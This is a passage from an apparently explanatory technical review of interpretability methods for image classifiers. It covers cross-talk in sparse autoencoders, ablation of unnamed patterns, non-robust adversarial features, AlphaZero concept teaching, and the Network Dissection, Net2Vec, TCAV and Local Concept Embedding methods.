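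Suppose two patterns have an overlap of 0.8 but are active together in only one patch in a thousand, and the product of their activations in those patches averages 4. Their interference is 0.8 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0032. A second pair has an overlap of only 0.2 but is active together in a fifth of patches, with the same average product, so its interference is 0.16, or 50 times as much. Someone who looked only for similar directions would investigate the first pair, even though the second interferes more.

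This number describes how the patterns' contributions combine in the reconstruction, and a high value isn't necessarily bad. The encoder matters more for explaining puzzling prototype images. In the earlier example with fur, wheels and lettering, an encoder whose weights equalled the directions gave a patch with lettering at strength 2 a fur score of 1.2. Patches with strong lettering would therefore outrank patches with faint fur, and letters would appear among the prototype images for fur.

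Costa and Tolooshams call this cross-talk. Multiplying the puzzling pattern's encoder weights by another pattern's direction and score gives the amount that the other pattern adds to the puzzling one. If another pattern supplies most of the activation in some prototype images, removing those images may make the rest easy to name. Costa and Tolooshams used a small language model and handwritten digits in their experiments, so it remains unknown how common cross-talk is in convolutional networks.

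### An order for the checks

It saves time to begin with checks that use the existing patterns and leave retraining until later.

1. Compare the whole set with the random directions from the human test. If people named the random ones about as often, the names are not evidence of anything, and the test or the display needs work before anyone diagnoses a single pattern.
2. Look at images from the full range of activations, then edit the colour, sharpness, orientation and background of the strongest ones. This takes minutes and may reveal the property straight away.
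3. Test for artefacts of the input. Use silhouettes if the method cuts up images, and shifted photographs if it doesn't.
4. For an SAE, calculate the cross-talk in the prototype images and look for patterns that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.
5. Run the method at least three more times with different random starts, and once on each half of the images. A cosine above about 0.8 and largely the same top images are reasonable signs that a pattern has returned. If it hasn't, check whether a group of patterns covers the same images. If no group does either, drop the pattern or switch to a more stable method.
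6. Halve and double the number of patterns.
7. Factorise the pattern's top patches at an earlier layer. This comes late because it produces a new set of patterns, and people have to judge those as well.
8. Try a method with different assumptions, such as ICA after NMF. If it returns the same pattern and people still can't name it, the next thing to test is whether the network's predictions depend on it.

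## When the network uses a pattern people do not recognise

A pattern can pass all these checks and still mean nothing to people. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed for this but thought it mattered little, because their incoherent patterns had low importance scores, or none at all. But the centre of a cluster that mixes unrelated segments represents none of them well, so moving activations towards it may have little consistent effect on the score, even if the network relies heavily on one of the things in the cluster. Removing a nameless pattern and measuring how the predictions change is a more direct test of whether it matters.

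### Removing a pattern that has no name

Removing a pattern requires only the network and the pattern's direction, so it works equally well for a pattern people recognise, such as "wheel", and one they don't, such as "pattern 17". One way to remove a pattern is to hide the parts of each image where it is strong. Graziani and colleagues warn that images with hidden parts differ from the training images, so the network may fail for that reason alone. Hiding parts also doesn't work for a pattern spread over the whole image, such as a faint regularity in the lighting.

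Changing the activations avoids the second problem and reduces the first. Suppose a layer has two channels, the nameless pattern has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the activation (4, 2). The image's score on the pattern is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. Removing the pattern completely leaves (1.6, −1.2), but a layer ending in ReLU never outputs negative numbers. Lowering the score to its average over other images is safer. If that average is 3, the activation becomes (3.4, 1.2).

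If the category "police van" has weights of (1, 1) and "ambulance" has weights of (1.5, −0.3), the van's score falls from 6 to 4.6 and the ambulance's from 5.4 to 4.74, so the prediction changes to "ambulance". The share of predictions that change in this way over a few hundred held-out images shows how much the network depends on the pattern, even if people do not recognise it.

The result needs a comparison, because almost any damage to a layer changes some predictions. Graziani and colleagues compared zeroing the weights most involved in their patterns with zeroing random weights. But removing one pattern for the category "lionfish" meant zeroing 204 of 2,048 weights, which must have affected other patterns too. Subtracting a single direction affects other patterns less. The comparison should then use random directions, with each change scaled to the same length as the change for the real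 pattern. Without the scaling, removing a random direction will nearly always seem harmless, because activations usually have only a small component along it.

If removing the pattern hardly changes the predictions, the network may still use it, because a near-duplicate may carry the same information. It is worth removing both together before dismissing either. It also helps to do the reverse, raising the pattern's score in images where it is low to see whether the category's score rises.

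A pattern that matters in these tests can be foreign to people in different ways. They may recognise it but not expect the network to use it, see it but have no word for it, or be unable to see it.

### Recognisable but unexpected

The basketball jerseys belong to the first kind. Anyone can recognise a jersey, but few people would expect it to matter more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images from the basketball category and found a jersey in 48 of them. Pieces of jersey scattered over a blank image were enough for Inception-V3 to classify the image as "basketball".

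A clue is useful if it is common in the category and rare elsewhere, and the figure of 48 in 50 measures only how common it is. Trees, for example, could appear in 48 of 50 pictures of a bird without helping to identify it. Jerseys are rare in most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but they also appear in pictures of other sports. Graziani and colleagues looked for the patterns that best separate rugby balls from soccer balls. The ball's shape ranked first for rugby, and its surface pattern ranked first for soccer. Players' jerseys and socks appeared only in the third pattern, along with the rest of the scene.

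These patterns score well on any test of understandability, and they are often the most useful that discovery finds. Once an engineer knows about the jerseys, the obvious next step is to collect photographs of basketballs in driveways and shops and see how many the network gets right.

### Visible but without a common name

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared what people and VGG-16 treat as similar. For people, they used a public collection of 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, in which someone sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. They then showed VGG-16 24,102 photographs of the same objects and recorded the activations just before the final layer. In each set of three, they treated the two pictures whose activation vectors had the largest dot product as the most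 similar pair, and the third as the network's odd one out.

They used 20 million such choices to fit a small set of dimensions that predict the network's answers, and fitted another set for the human answers. An object's value on each dimension is either zero or positive, and most are zero. Predicting the network's answers took 70 dimensions, and predicting the human answers took 68.

Twelve people then labelled the network's dimensions. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, also sorted both sets into semantic (what a thing is or what it is for), visual, mixed and unclear. They rated 6 of the network's 70 dimensions (8.57%) and 5 of the 68 human dimensions (7.35%) as unclear. Failing to name a pattern is therefore poor evidence that it is alien to people, since dimensions derived from people's own judgements were unclear nearly as often.

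The larger difference was that most of the human dimensions were semantic, while many of the network's were visual, such as "green", "round" or "stringy", or a mixture, such as "green and organic". People can see all of these properties, but they mostly sort objects by others. The visual bias was even stronger in the convolutional layers. The raters also judged the network's dimensions less interpretable overall.

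The dimensions that people named with confidence are more worrying for a practitioner. Heatmaps, artificial images and edits to colour, shape and background all seemed to confirm the names. Mahner and colleagues then matched each human dimension with the most similar one from the network and looked at the photographs on which the two disagreed. On the network's "animal" dimension, some animals had very low values, while cages, mesh and various natural objects had high ones, so "animal" may be only the nearest word for a visual property that has no name. The network's "string" dimension included things that were not like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

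Six pictures of animals would not have revealed the cages, which suggests an extra check after people have agreed on a name. Researchers can look for photographs that show the named thing but barely activate the pattern, and for photographs that activate it strongly without showing the thing. If there are many of either, the name is only approximate.

Mahner and colleagues also deleted one dimension at a time from the prediction for each set of three pictures and recorded how much the probability of the choice changed. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement between their answers is weak evidence that they use the same concepts.

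The comparison has limits. People may draw on more knowledge about objects when judging similarity at leisure than when recognising them at a glance, and Mahner and colleagues accept that human recognition might have a visual bias too. The method also required dimensions to be sparse and non-negative to make them easier to interpret, so a different method might well have found more than six unclear ones.

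### Texture and shape

Texture is another property that people see but seldom use to identify things. Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They tested this with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Ghorbani and colleagues thought their own experiment with scattered pieces fitted this finding.

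Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a network to choose between conflicting cues. Such a test shows which cue the network favours, but the network might have managed perfectly well with the other one alone. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse people and networks performed. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer training methods and architectures such as ConvNeXt reduce this reliance considerably.

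Local shape can explain the scattered pieces as well as texture can. A piece of a lionfish contains the outlines of its spines as well as the pattern of its skin, and scattering the pieces destroys only their overall arrangement. Local shape also fits the dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things that Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16. So when the prototype images for a nameless pattern show unrelated objects, it makes sense to compare the objects' small contours as well as their surfaces.

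Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images rely more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Someone investigating a puzzling pattern from a medical network should therefore probably start by changing the colours in the images.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The best evidence for imperceptible patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes often alter patterns that help to predict the category but that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as faults in the network.

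They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0,

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

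A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an adversary can make it misleading with a small change to the input. As a simplified example that ignores the scaling, suppose ear shape has a value of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a faint pixel pattern has values of +0.05 and −0.05, and an adversary can shift either feature by up to 0.1. Both features separate unaltered images of cats and dogs perfectly. The adversary can reduce a cat's ear-shape value only to 0.9, but can change its pixel-pattern value from +0.05 to −0.05, the value for a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ear shape over the pixel pattern.

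To test whether real photographs contain such features, they built a training set in which only the invisible features matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong category for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every cat, say, becomes a "dog".
3. Change the image very slightly, until the network assigns it to the wrong category.
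4. Give the image that wrong category as its new label. To a person, it is a normal picture of a cat with the label "dog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
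|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy, 43.7%, but the most striking result. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call every cat a dog and get almost everything wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for normal photographs.

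The features also do not seem to be quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. One would expect this if the networks had picked up similar invisible features from the data.

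### What critics disputed

In one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Gabriel Goh showed that visible features can leak into the version with random labels. In the example above, random labels make ear shape useless, because half of the images labelled "cat" have a dog's ears. But if the alteration moves every image's ear shape by 0.1 towards its new label, a weak link between ears and labels returns, and a network can learn from it. The original team agrees in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this can happen. It can't happen with the fixed rule, because an ear shape of 0.9 still strongly indicates the wrong label. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

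Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. So some adversarial examples are just faults. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule this out, only to show that useful invisible features also exist.

Eric Wallace raised a different doubt in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, relabelled the 50,000 training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 that were wrong. A new network trained on these mistakes reached 49.7% on normal test images, although the training images themselves were unaltered. Wallace concludes that the new network copies the old one through the old one's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say that it fits their account, because the new network copies features that work.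 In their example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as "frog", and a new network trained on that label then learns the same association.

Green backgrounds are visible, though, so Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels isn't enough to prove that a feature is imperceptible. In the original experiment, the argument for imperceptibility depends on how small the changes were, and a small change does not guarantee a wholly invisible feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to visible ones. The fine grain of fur might be an example, since it is hard to notice but occurs wherever there is fur. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset and have no such link. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples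 Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as always noise-like and meaningless to humans.

People may also detect more than they realise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they did much better than chance. Choosing between labels is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, but the result suggests that there is no sharp boundary between features people can see and features they cannot.

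Despite these objections, the finding that some predictive features go unnoticed by people still stands, and it is a problem for concept discovery. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while an ordinary network relies on such features, explanations of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Explanations that are both would require changing how the network learns. Ilyas and colleagues studied whole networks and did not run a discovery method, so their experiments do not show which discovered patterns, if any, represent these features.

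To find patterns that people may be unable to see, a practitioner can make changes to the images that people barely notice, such as adding a very slight blur or a little noise, or saving the file again with stronger compression. If these changes remove most of a pattern's activation but hardly affect other patterns in the layer, the pattern probably depends on fine detail. The practitioner can then compare its activation with what is known about the files, such as the camera, format or location. If the pattern follows the camera model, it can be explained even though nobody can see it in the photographs.

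### Whether people can learn an unfamiliar pattern

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn a network's unfamiliar patterns. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a convolutional network, whose feature map has one position for each square of the board, with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

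They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version presumably knows something there that the weaker one doesn't. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one from its search. They then looked for the direction v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move,

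where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and the worse continuation. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so the actual calculation must require some positive difference.) Suppose that a layer has two channels and that z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, 1) after the first move and (2, −1) after the second. Only the first channel is higher in the better continuation both times, so v points along it. The method needs no labels, because AlphaZero's own preferences take their place.

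Most of the resulting directions were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. The requirement that the student start out this weak was enough to rule out 97.6% of the concepts.

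The second filter tested for novelty. It rebuilt each direction from activations in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from activations in human games, and kept the direction only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always more accurate. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different for each person, without names or explanations. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

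| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so people may be able to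 use a pattern that nobody can put into words.

The evidence for this is thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error appears to be too small. With 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, all in whole puzzles, it has to be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 from the published figures. The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions would have helped to settle this.

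The same approach would be easy to try with images, and adding a control group would take little extra work. People could see 20 or 30 photographs one at a time, guess whether each activates the pattern, and learn the answer after each guess. They would then judge new photographs without feedback, while a second group did the same for a random direction. If the first group did clearly better, the pattern would be learnable, even if people in that group described it differently or not at all. This can only work for patterns that people can see. The AlphaZero study gives little reason to expect success with the invisible features in photographs, because every piece on a chessboard is visible.

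### How common foreign patterns are

Graziani and colleagues, unlike more pessimistic researchers, report that people readily understand most of the patterns they found. Thirty people picked the intruder among five pictures 88% of the time, and for every question more than 91% of them agreed with names that other participants had given. Agreeing with a name is easier than thinking of one, and the intruder test had only ten questions. But only six of 70 dimensions in VGG-16 were unclear, which also suggests that most of the patterns are understandable.

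Other research finds similarities between networks and people. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and found some that recur across them, including ones for simple image statistics and for the meaning of a scene. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game.

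The overlap between human concepts and the network's may shrink in deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Another possible explanation is that human concepts merge with others as the network works towards a move, as visual concepts do in the late layers of a classifier.

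People can probably understand most of the patterns that discovery returns from late layers of a network trained on everyday photographs, but much of what the network uses may lie outside those patterns. The network that Graziani and colleagues studied kept most of its accuracy without its five most important patterns, and MCD's patterns covered only half of the squared length of the classifier's weights. Nobody has tested whether people could understand what the patterns leave out.

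In a 2023 AIhub interview, *Exploring layers in deep learning models*, Graziani hopes that concept discovery will suggest new hypotheses in biology, chemistry and medicine, where people may not yet have the right concepts. A method that returned only patterns people could already name would be of little use for this.

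## Testing concepts that people have defined and labelled

Supervised concept methods start from a concept that people have chosen and labelled, such as a pedestrian's head. People therefore don't have to work out what a pattern means afterwards, as they do with unsupervised discovery. The result is also easy to check by testing whether a head detector finds the heads in new labelled images.

Schwalbe describes the aim as finding out whether a layer contains information about a concept, how well and in what form. Three well-known methods appeared within a year of one another and differ mainly in what they take to represent the concept. Network Dissection uses a single channel, Net2Vec a weighted set of channels, and TCAV the direction that a linear classifier learns.

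### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat every channel as a possible detector for each concept in Broden, which they assembled for this purpose. For one channel and one concept, the method has four steps:

1. Run the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
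3. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the labelled mask and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them, with both counts summed over all images.

If a channel marks 300 pixels, the wheel masks cover 500, and the two overlap on 200, the score is 200/600, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, which is a loose match. But the 0.5% threshold makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If black covers 10% of all pixels, a channel that marks only black pixels scores at most about 0.5/10, or 0.05. No channel can reach 0.04 for a colour that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels.

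To check Network Dissection's labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with a channel's strongest regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of 256 channels had a human-written description that raters accepted. For these channels, raters accepted Network Dissection's label 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the human descriptions in a second check. In the first layer, the corresponding figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure to Broden having too few simple colours and textures to describe most of that layer's channels. The gap between the two figures directly measures what a fixed list of concepts can miss in channels that people can describe.

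They also tested whether single channels are unusually easy to interpret. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of all the old ones. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so the rotated layer contains the same information. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Single channels are therefore much easier to interpret than random directions, though Fong and Vedaldi found that learned combinations do better still.

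### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi keep Network Dissection's thresholds but learn a weight for each channel. Net2Vec's output at a position is

σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …),

where a is 1 if the channel exceeds its threshold there and 0 if it doesn't, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The method marks the position if the output is above 0.5, that is, if the sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights to match the labelled masks and gives the concept's pixels extra weight, because most concepts fill only a small part of an image.

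Suppose the weights for "tree" are 2 for a green channel, 1 for a wood channel and −3 for a sky channel. Where green and wood are both active, the sum is 3 and the output is 0.95, so the position counts as tree. Where green and sky are active, the sum is −1 and the output is 0.27. The formula has no constant term, so green alone (a sum of 2) is enough for a position to count as tree, and this detector would mark a lawn as a tree unless other channels lowered the sum.

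A second version has the simpler task of detecting whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. It averages each channel over all positions and, unlike the first version, includes a constant. It needed more channels, with accuracy levelling off at about 15 for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. In the first version, using too many channels made the masks for materials and object parts slightly worse on held-out images, probably because the extra weights fitted chance details of the training images.

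### TCAV

Network Dissection and Net2Vec test whether a layer represents a concept. TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), also tests whether the network's score for a category responds to that concept. Users can pick the concepts after training and need only example images, not masks marking where each concept appears.

TCAV takes the concept's direction, v, from a linear classifier trained on images with and without the concept. For each image of a category, the gradient g gives the rate at which the category's score changes with each activation. The product v·g is therefore the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the category's images for which this product is positive.

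For a layer with two channels and the direction (0.6, 0.8), five images might give:

| Image | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 5 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |

Three of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

The score ignores the size of the products. If the fifth gradient were (−3, −3), its product would be −4.2 and the score would still be 0.6. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses the average product instead, which is 0.1 for the table and −0.46 after this change. Reporting both numbers makes sense because together they help distinguish a concept that slightly raises the class score in most images and sharply lowers it in a few from one that has almost no effect.

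### Comparison with random directions

A TCAV score of 0.6 means little by itself, because an unrelated direction can have the same score. The direction (−0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to the one in the example, and its products are −0.8, −0.1, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the five are positive, so its score is also 0.6.

The usual check is to replace the concept's images with random photographs and train a new direction in the same way. Repeating this many times gives a set of random scores, and retraining the concept's direction gives a second set. A t-test estimates how often a difference this large between the two sets would arise by chance. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* describes a two-sided test, since a concept may lower a category's score as well as raise it. Directions learned from random photographs are a better comparison than arbitrary lists of numbers, because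 they come from the same kind of data and the same training.

Scores near 1 need this check too, especially in late layers. In ResNet-50, everything after the last feature map is linear, so the gradient is the same for every image and any direction scores either 0 or 1. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, calculated products for stripes, zigzags and dots on 500 zebra photographs. In the deepest ResNet-50 layer they tested, 500 of the 1,500 products were positive. The obvious explanation is that one concept, presumably stripes, had a TCAV score of 1 and the other two scored 0. A random direction there would score 1 about half the time, so a score of 1 from a single run is weak evidence that the direction raises the category's score. A score of 1 in all 15 of 15 runs is much stronger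 evidence.

A very small difference can also be statistically significant if there are enough runs. If someone tests 20 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level, one will pass on average. Researchers should therefore choose the concepts before testing starts, and use a stricter threshold if there are many.

### One vector for each labelled image

Net2Vec and TCAV represent a concept with one direction for the whole set of examples, which can hide differences between them. If the best vector is (1, −0.6) for near cars and (−0.6, 1) for distant cars, the average is (0.2, 0.2), which describes neither group. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that even 50 to 100 training images are enough to average away the smaller groups. They instead fit a separate vector to every labelled image, called a Guided Concept Projection Vector in the 2023 version of their work and a Local Concept Embedding in the later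 version.

For one image with a mask of, say, a car, the method works like this:

1. Take the layer's feature map and start with a weight of zero for every channel.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the results and resize the sum to 100 by 100 pixels.
3. Squeeze the values into the range from 0 to 1 and compare them with the mask. If the car fills 5% of the image, its pixels get a weight of 0.95 and the rest get 0.05.
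4. Adjust the weights to improve the match, and repeat this 50 times.

The final list of weights is the vector for that car in that image. After repeating this for all the labelled images, researchers can cluster the vectors. Several clusters within one concept suggest that it has sub-concepts, and a cluster that contains two concepts suggests that the network represents them similarly. A vector far from all the others is an outlier.

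The vector depends on the background as well as the object, because it separates the two. In Mikriukov and colleagues' example, the vector for a cat on a sofa might represent "fluffy, but not sofa", and the vector for a cat beside a dog "fluffy, but not dog". They consider this dependence on background useful for finding errors that depend on context. However, two clusters of cat vectors may also reflect different surroundings rather than different kinds of cat.

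A good match with the mask is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. In ResNet-50's last feature map, a vector has far more weights (2,048) than there are positions to match (49), so it could reproduce almost any arrangement of marked positions, even a random one. A linear model can therefore overfit here, although Mikriukov and colleagues think it is too simple to do so. Similarity between vectors from different images is better evidence, because the fitting doesn't force the vectors for cars in two photographs to have similar weights.

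### Sub-concepts, outliers and confusions

Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks, three of them convolutional, on 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals, using 3,212 masks from 2,382 everyday photographs. In the two object detectors, the car vectors formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they formed only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because the classifiers' training photographs mostly show large objects. The vectors for people grouped by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree of clusters, so the number of groups is partly their decision. But a single vector for all cars would have hidden the difference between near and distant ones.

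The outliers included masks that traced only an animal's outline, photographs that showed only a person's hand, and a photograph of a cat and a dog together on a sofa. Finding broken masks is useful because they would also distort Net2Vec. Mikriukov and colleagues expect networks to make more mistakes on outliers, but leave testing this to future work.

Cars, buses and trucks overlapped in all the networks, as did buses with trains and cats with dogs. Mikriukov and colleagues examined the mixed clusters of vehicles and found two causes. Some vehicles had two labels, such as "car" and "truck", for the same region. The label "truck" also covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, even though these vehicles differ. An engineer could fix both problems by correcting the labels and splitting the category, without changing the network's design.

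Their measure of separation is very sensitive to labelling errors. For two concepts, it divides the smallest distance between a vector from one and a vector from the other by the largest distance within the combined set. If a single vehicle has the same mask under both labels, its two vectors are identical and the separation is zero, even if the other thousand vehicles are perfectly distinct. The measure is therefore useful for finding such errors but a poor guide to how much two concepts overlap.

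Cluster purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster, is more informative. For the convolutional networks, it was at most 0.47 (EfficientNet), 0.43 (YOLOv5) and 0.30 (MobileNetV3), so most vectors lay in clusters where another concept was more common. Nearest neighbours shared a concept more often, though more than a fifth still belonged to a different one.

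But overlap doesn't show that a network mistakes one thing for the other. Boats and elephants also had similar vectors in three of the networks, apparently because both often appear in or near water, but that is no reason to expect those networks to detect elephants in pictures of harbours. It is accurate to call the overlap "confusion" only if the network also mixes up the two things in its predictions, which takes a few minutes to check.

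### Results against Net2Vec

A Local Concept Embedding matched the mask of the image it was fitted to much better than Net2Vec did in the earlier layers. Its average overlap with the mask was between 0.55 and 0.70 in the convolutional networks. We can conclude little from this comparison, because the local vector was fitted using the same mask it was tested against.

To compare the methods on other images, Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the local vectors. The average for a whole concept did about as well as Net2Vec with only 16 channels, and worse than full Net2Vec. The averages for sub-clusters matched full Net2Vec or did slightly better. However, they used the best-matching sub-cluster for each concept, while Net2Vec had only one vector, so some of the improvement may come from having several to choose from. Network Dissection did worst. For detecting a concept, Net2Vec is simpler and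 works about as well. The local vectors are worth the extra work when the aim is to find differences among examples that share a label.

The most recent test gives a less varied picture. In April 2026, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, applied the method to convolutional networks trained in three ways on street scenes without labels. They looked at roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people:

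| Training | Clustering error | Segmentation score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from images | 0 | 0.457 |
| Matching altered copies of an image | 0.15 | 0.421 |
| Guessing where a patch came from | 0.24 | 0.349 |
| None (random weights) | 0.51 | not given |

The first network separated all five concepts, but cars and people overlapped in the second and third. Paulke and colleagues attribute the overlap to how often the two appear together. None of the networks showed distinct sub-concepts, so near and distant cars may not always form separate groups. However, the images were only 128 by 256 pixels, so few distant cars were large enough to see.

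Paulke and colleagues conclude that clearer separation is associated with better segmentation. Comparing three trained networks isn't enough to establish this, because their training methods differ in many other ways. The untrained network is a more useful comparison. About half of its vectors were grouped correctly even though its weights were random, so some of the grouping in trained networks must come from the images and masks.

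### How stable the vectors are

If someone trains a concept vector twice, the two vectors should point in nearly the same direction. In the 2023 stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues trained each vector 15 times in six convolutional networks and measured two things: the average cosine between runs, and the average F1 score when telling the concept from the other concepts. They multiplied the two to get a stability score. For YOLOv5, which detects objects, the results at one middle layer were:

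| What the vector covers | Cosine between runs | F1 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, averaged over positions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Positions, averaged over channels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Every channel at every position | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

A cosine of 0.62 is an angle of about 52°, so two runs on the same concept can give quite different directions that both work fairly well. This happens because the vectors have so many weights. In ResNet-50's last layer, a vector with one weight for each channel at each position has 100,352 weights. With 80 example images, a huge number of directions separate the training examples perfectly, and which one the classifier finds depends largely on its starting weights. Averaging over positions reduces the vector to 2,048 weights but loses the location of the concept. For most purposes the reduction is worth that loss, and Mikriukov and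 colleagues recommend averaging as the default.

They also varied the number of examples and advise using at least 40 to 60 images per concept, since 80 were rarely much better. That may be too few for real photographs. For the object detectors, the concepts were "legs", "head" and "torso", and each example consisted of one to five cut-out patches pasted onto random noise. The researchers had 100 patches per concept, so 80 training images with about three patches each would use roughly 90% of them. Unless the researchers kept some patches aside, the test images mostly repeated the training patches, which would make the concepts look easier to detect than they are.

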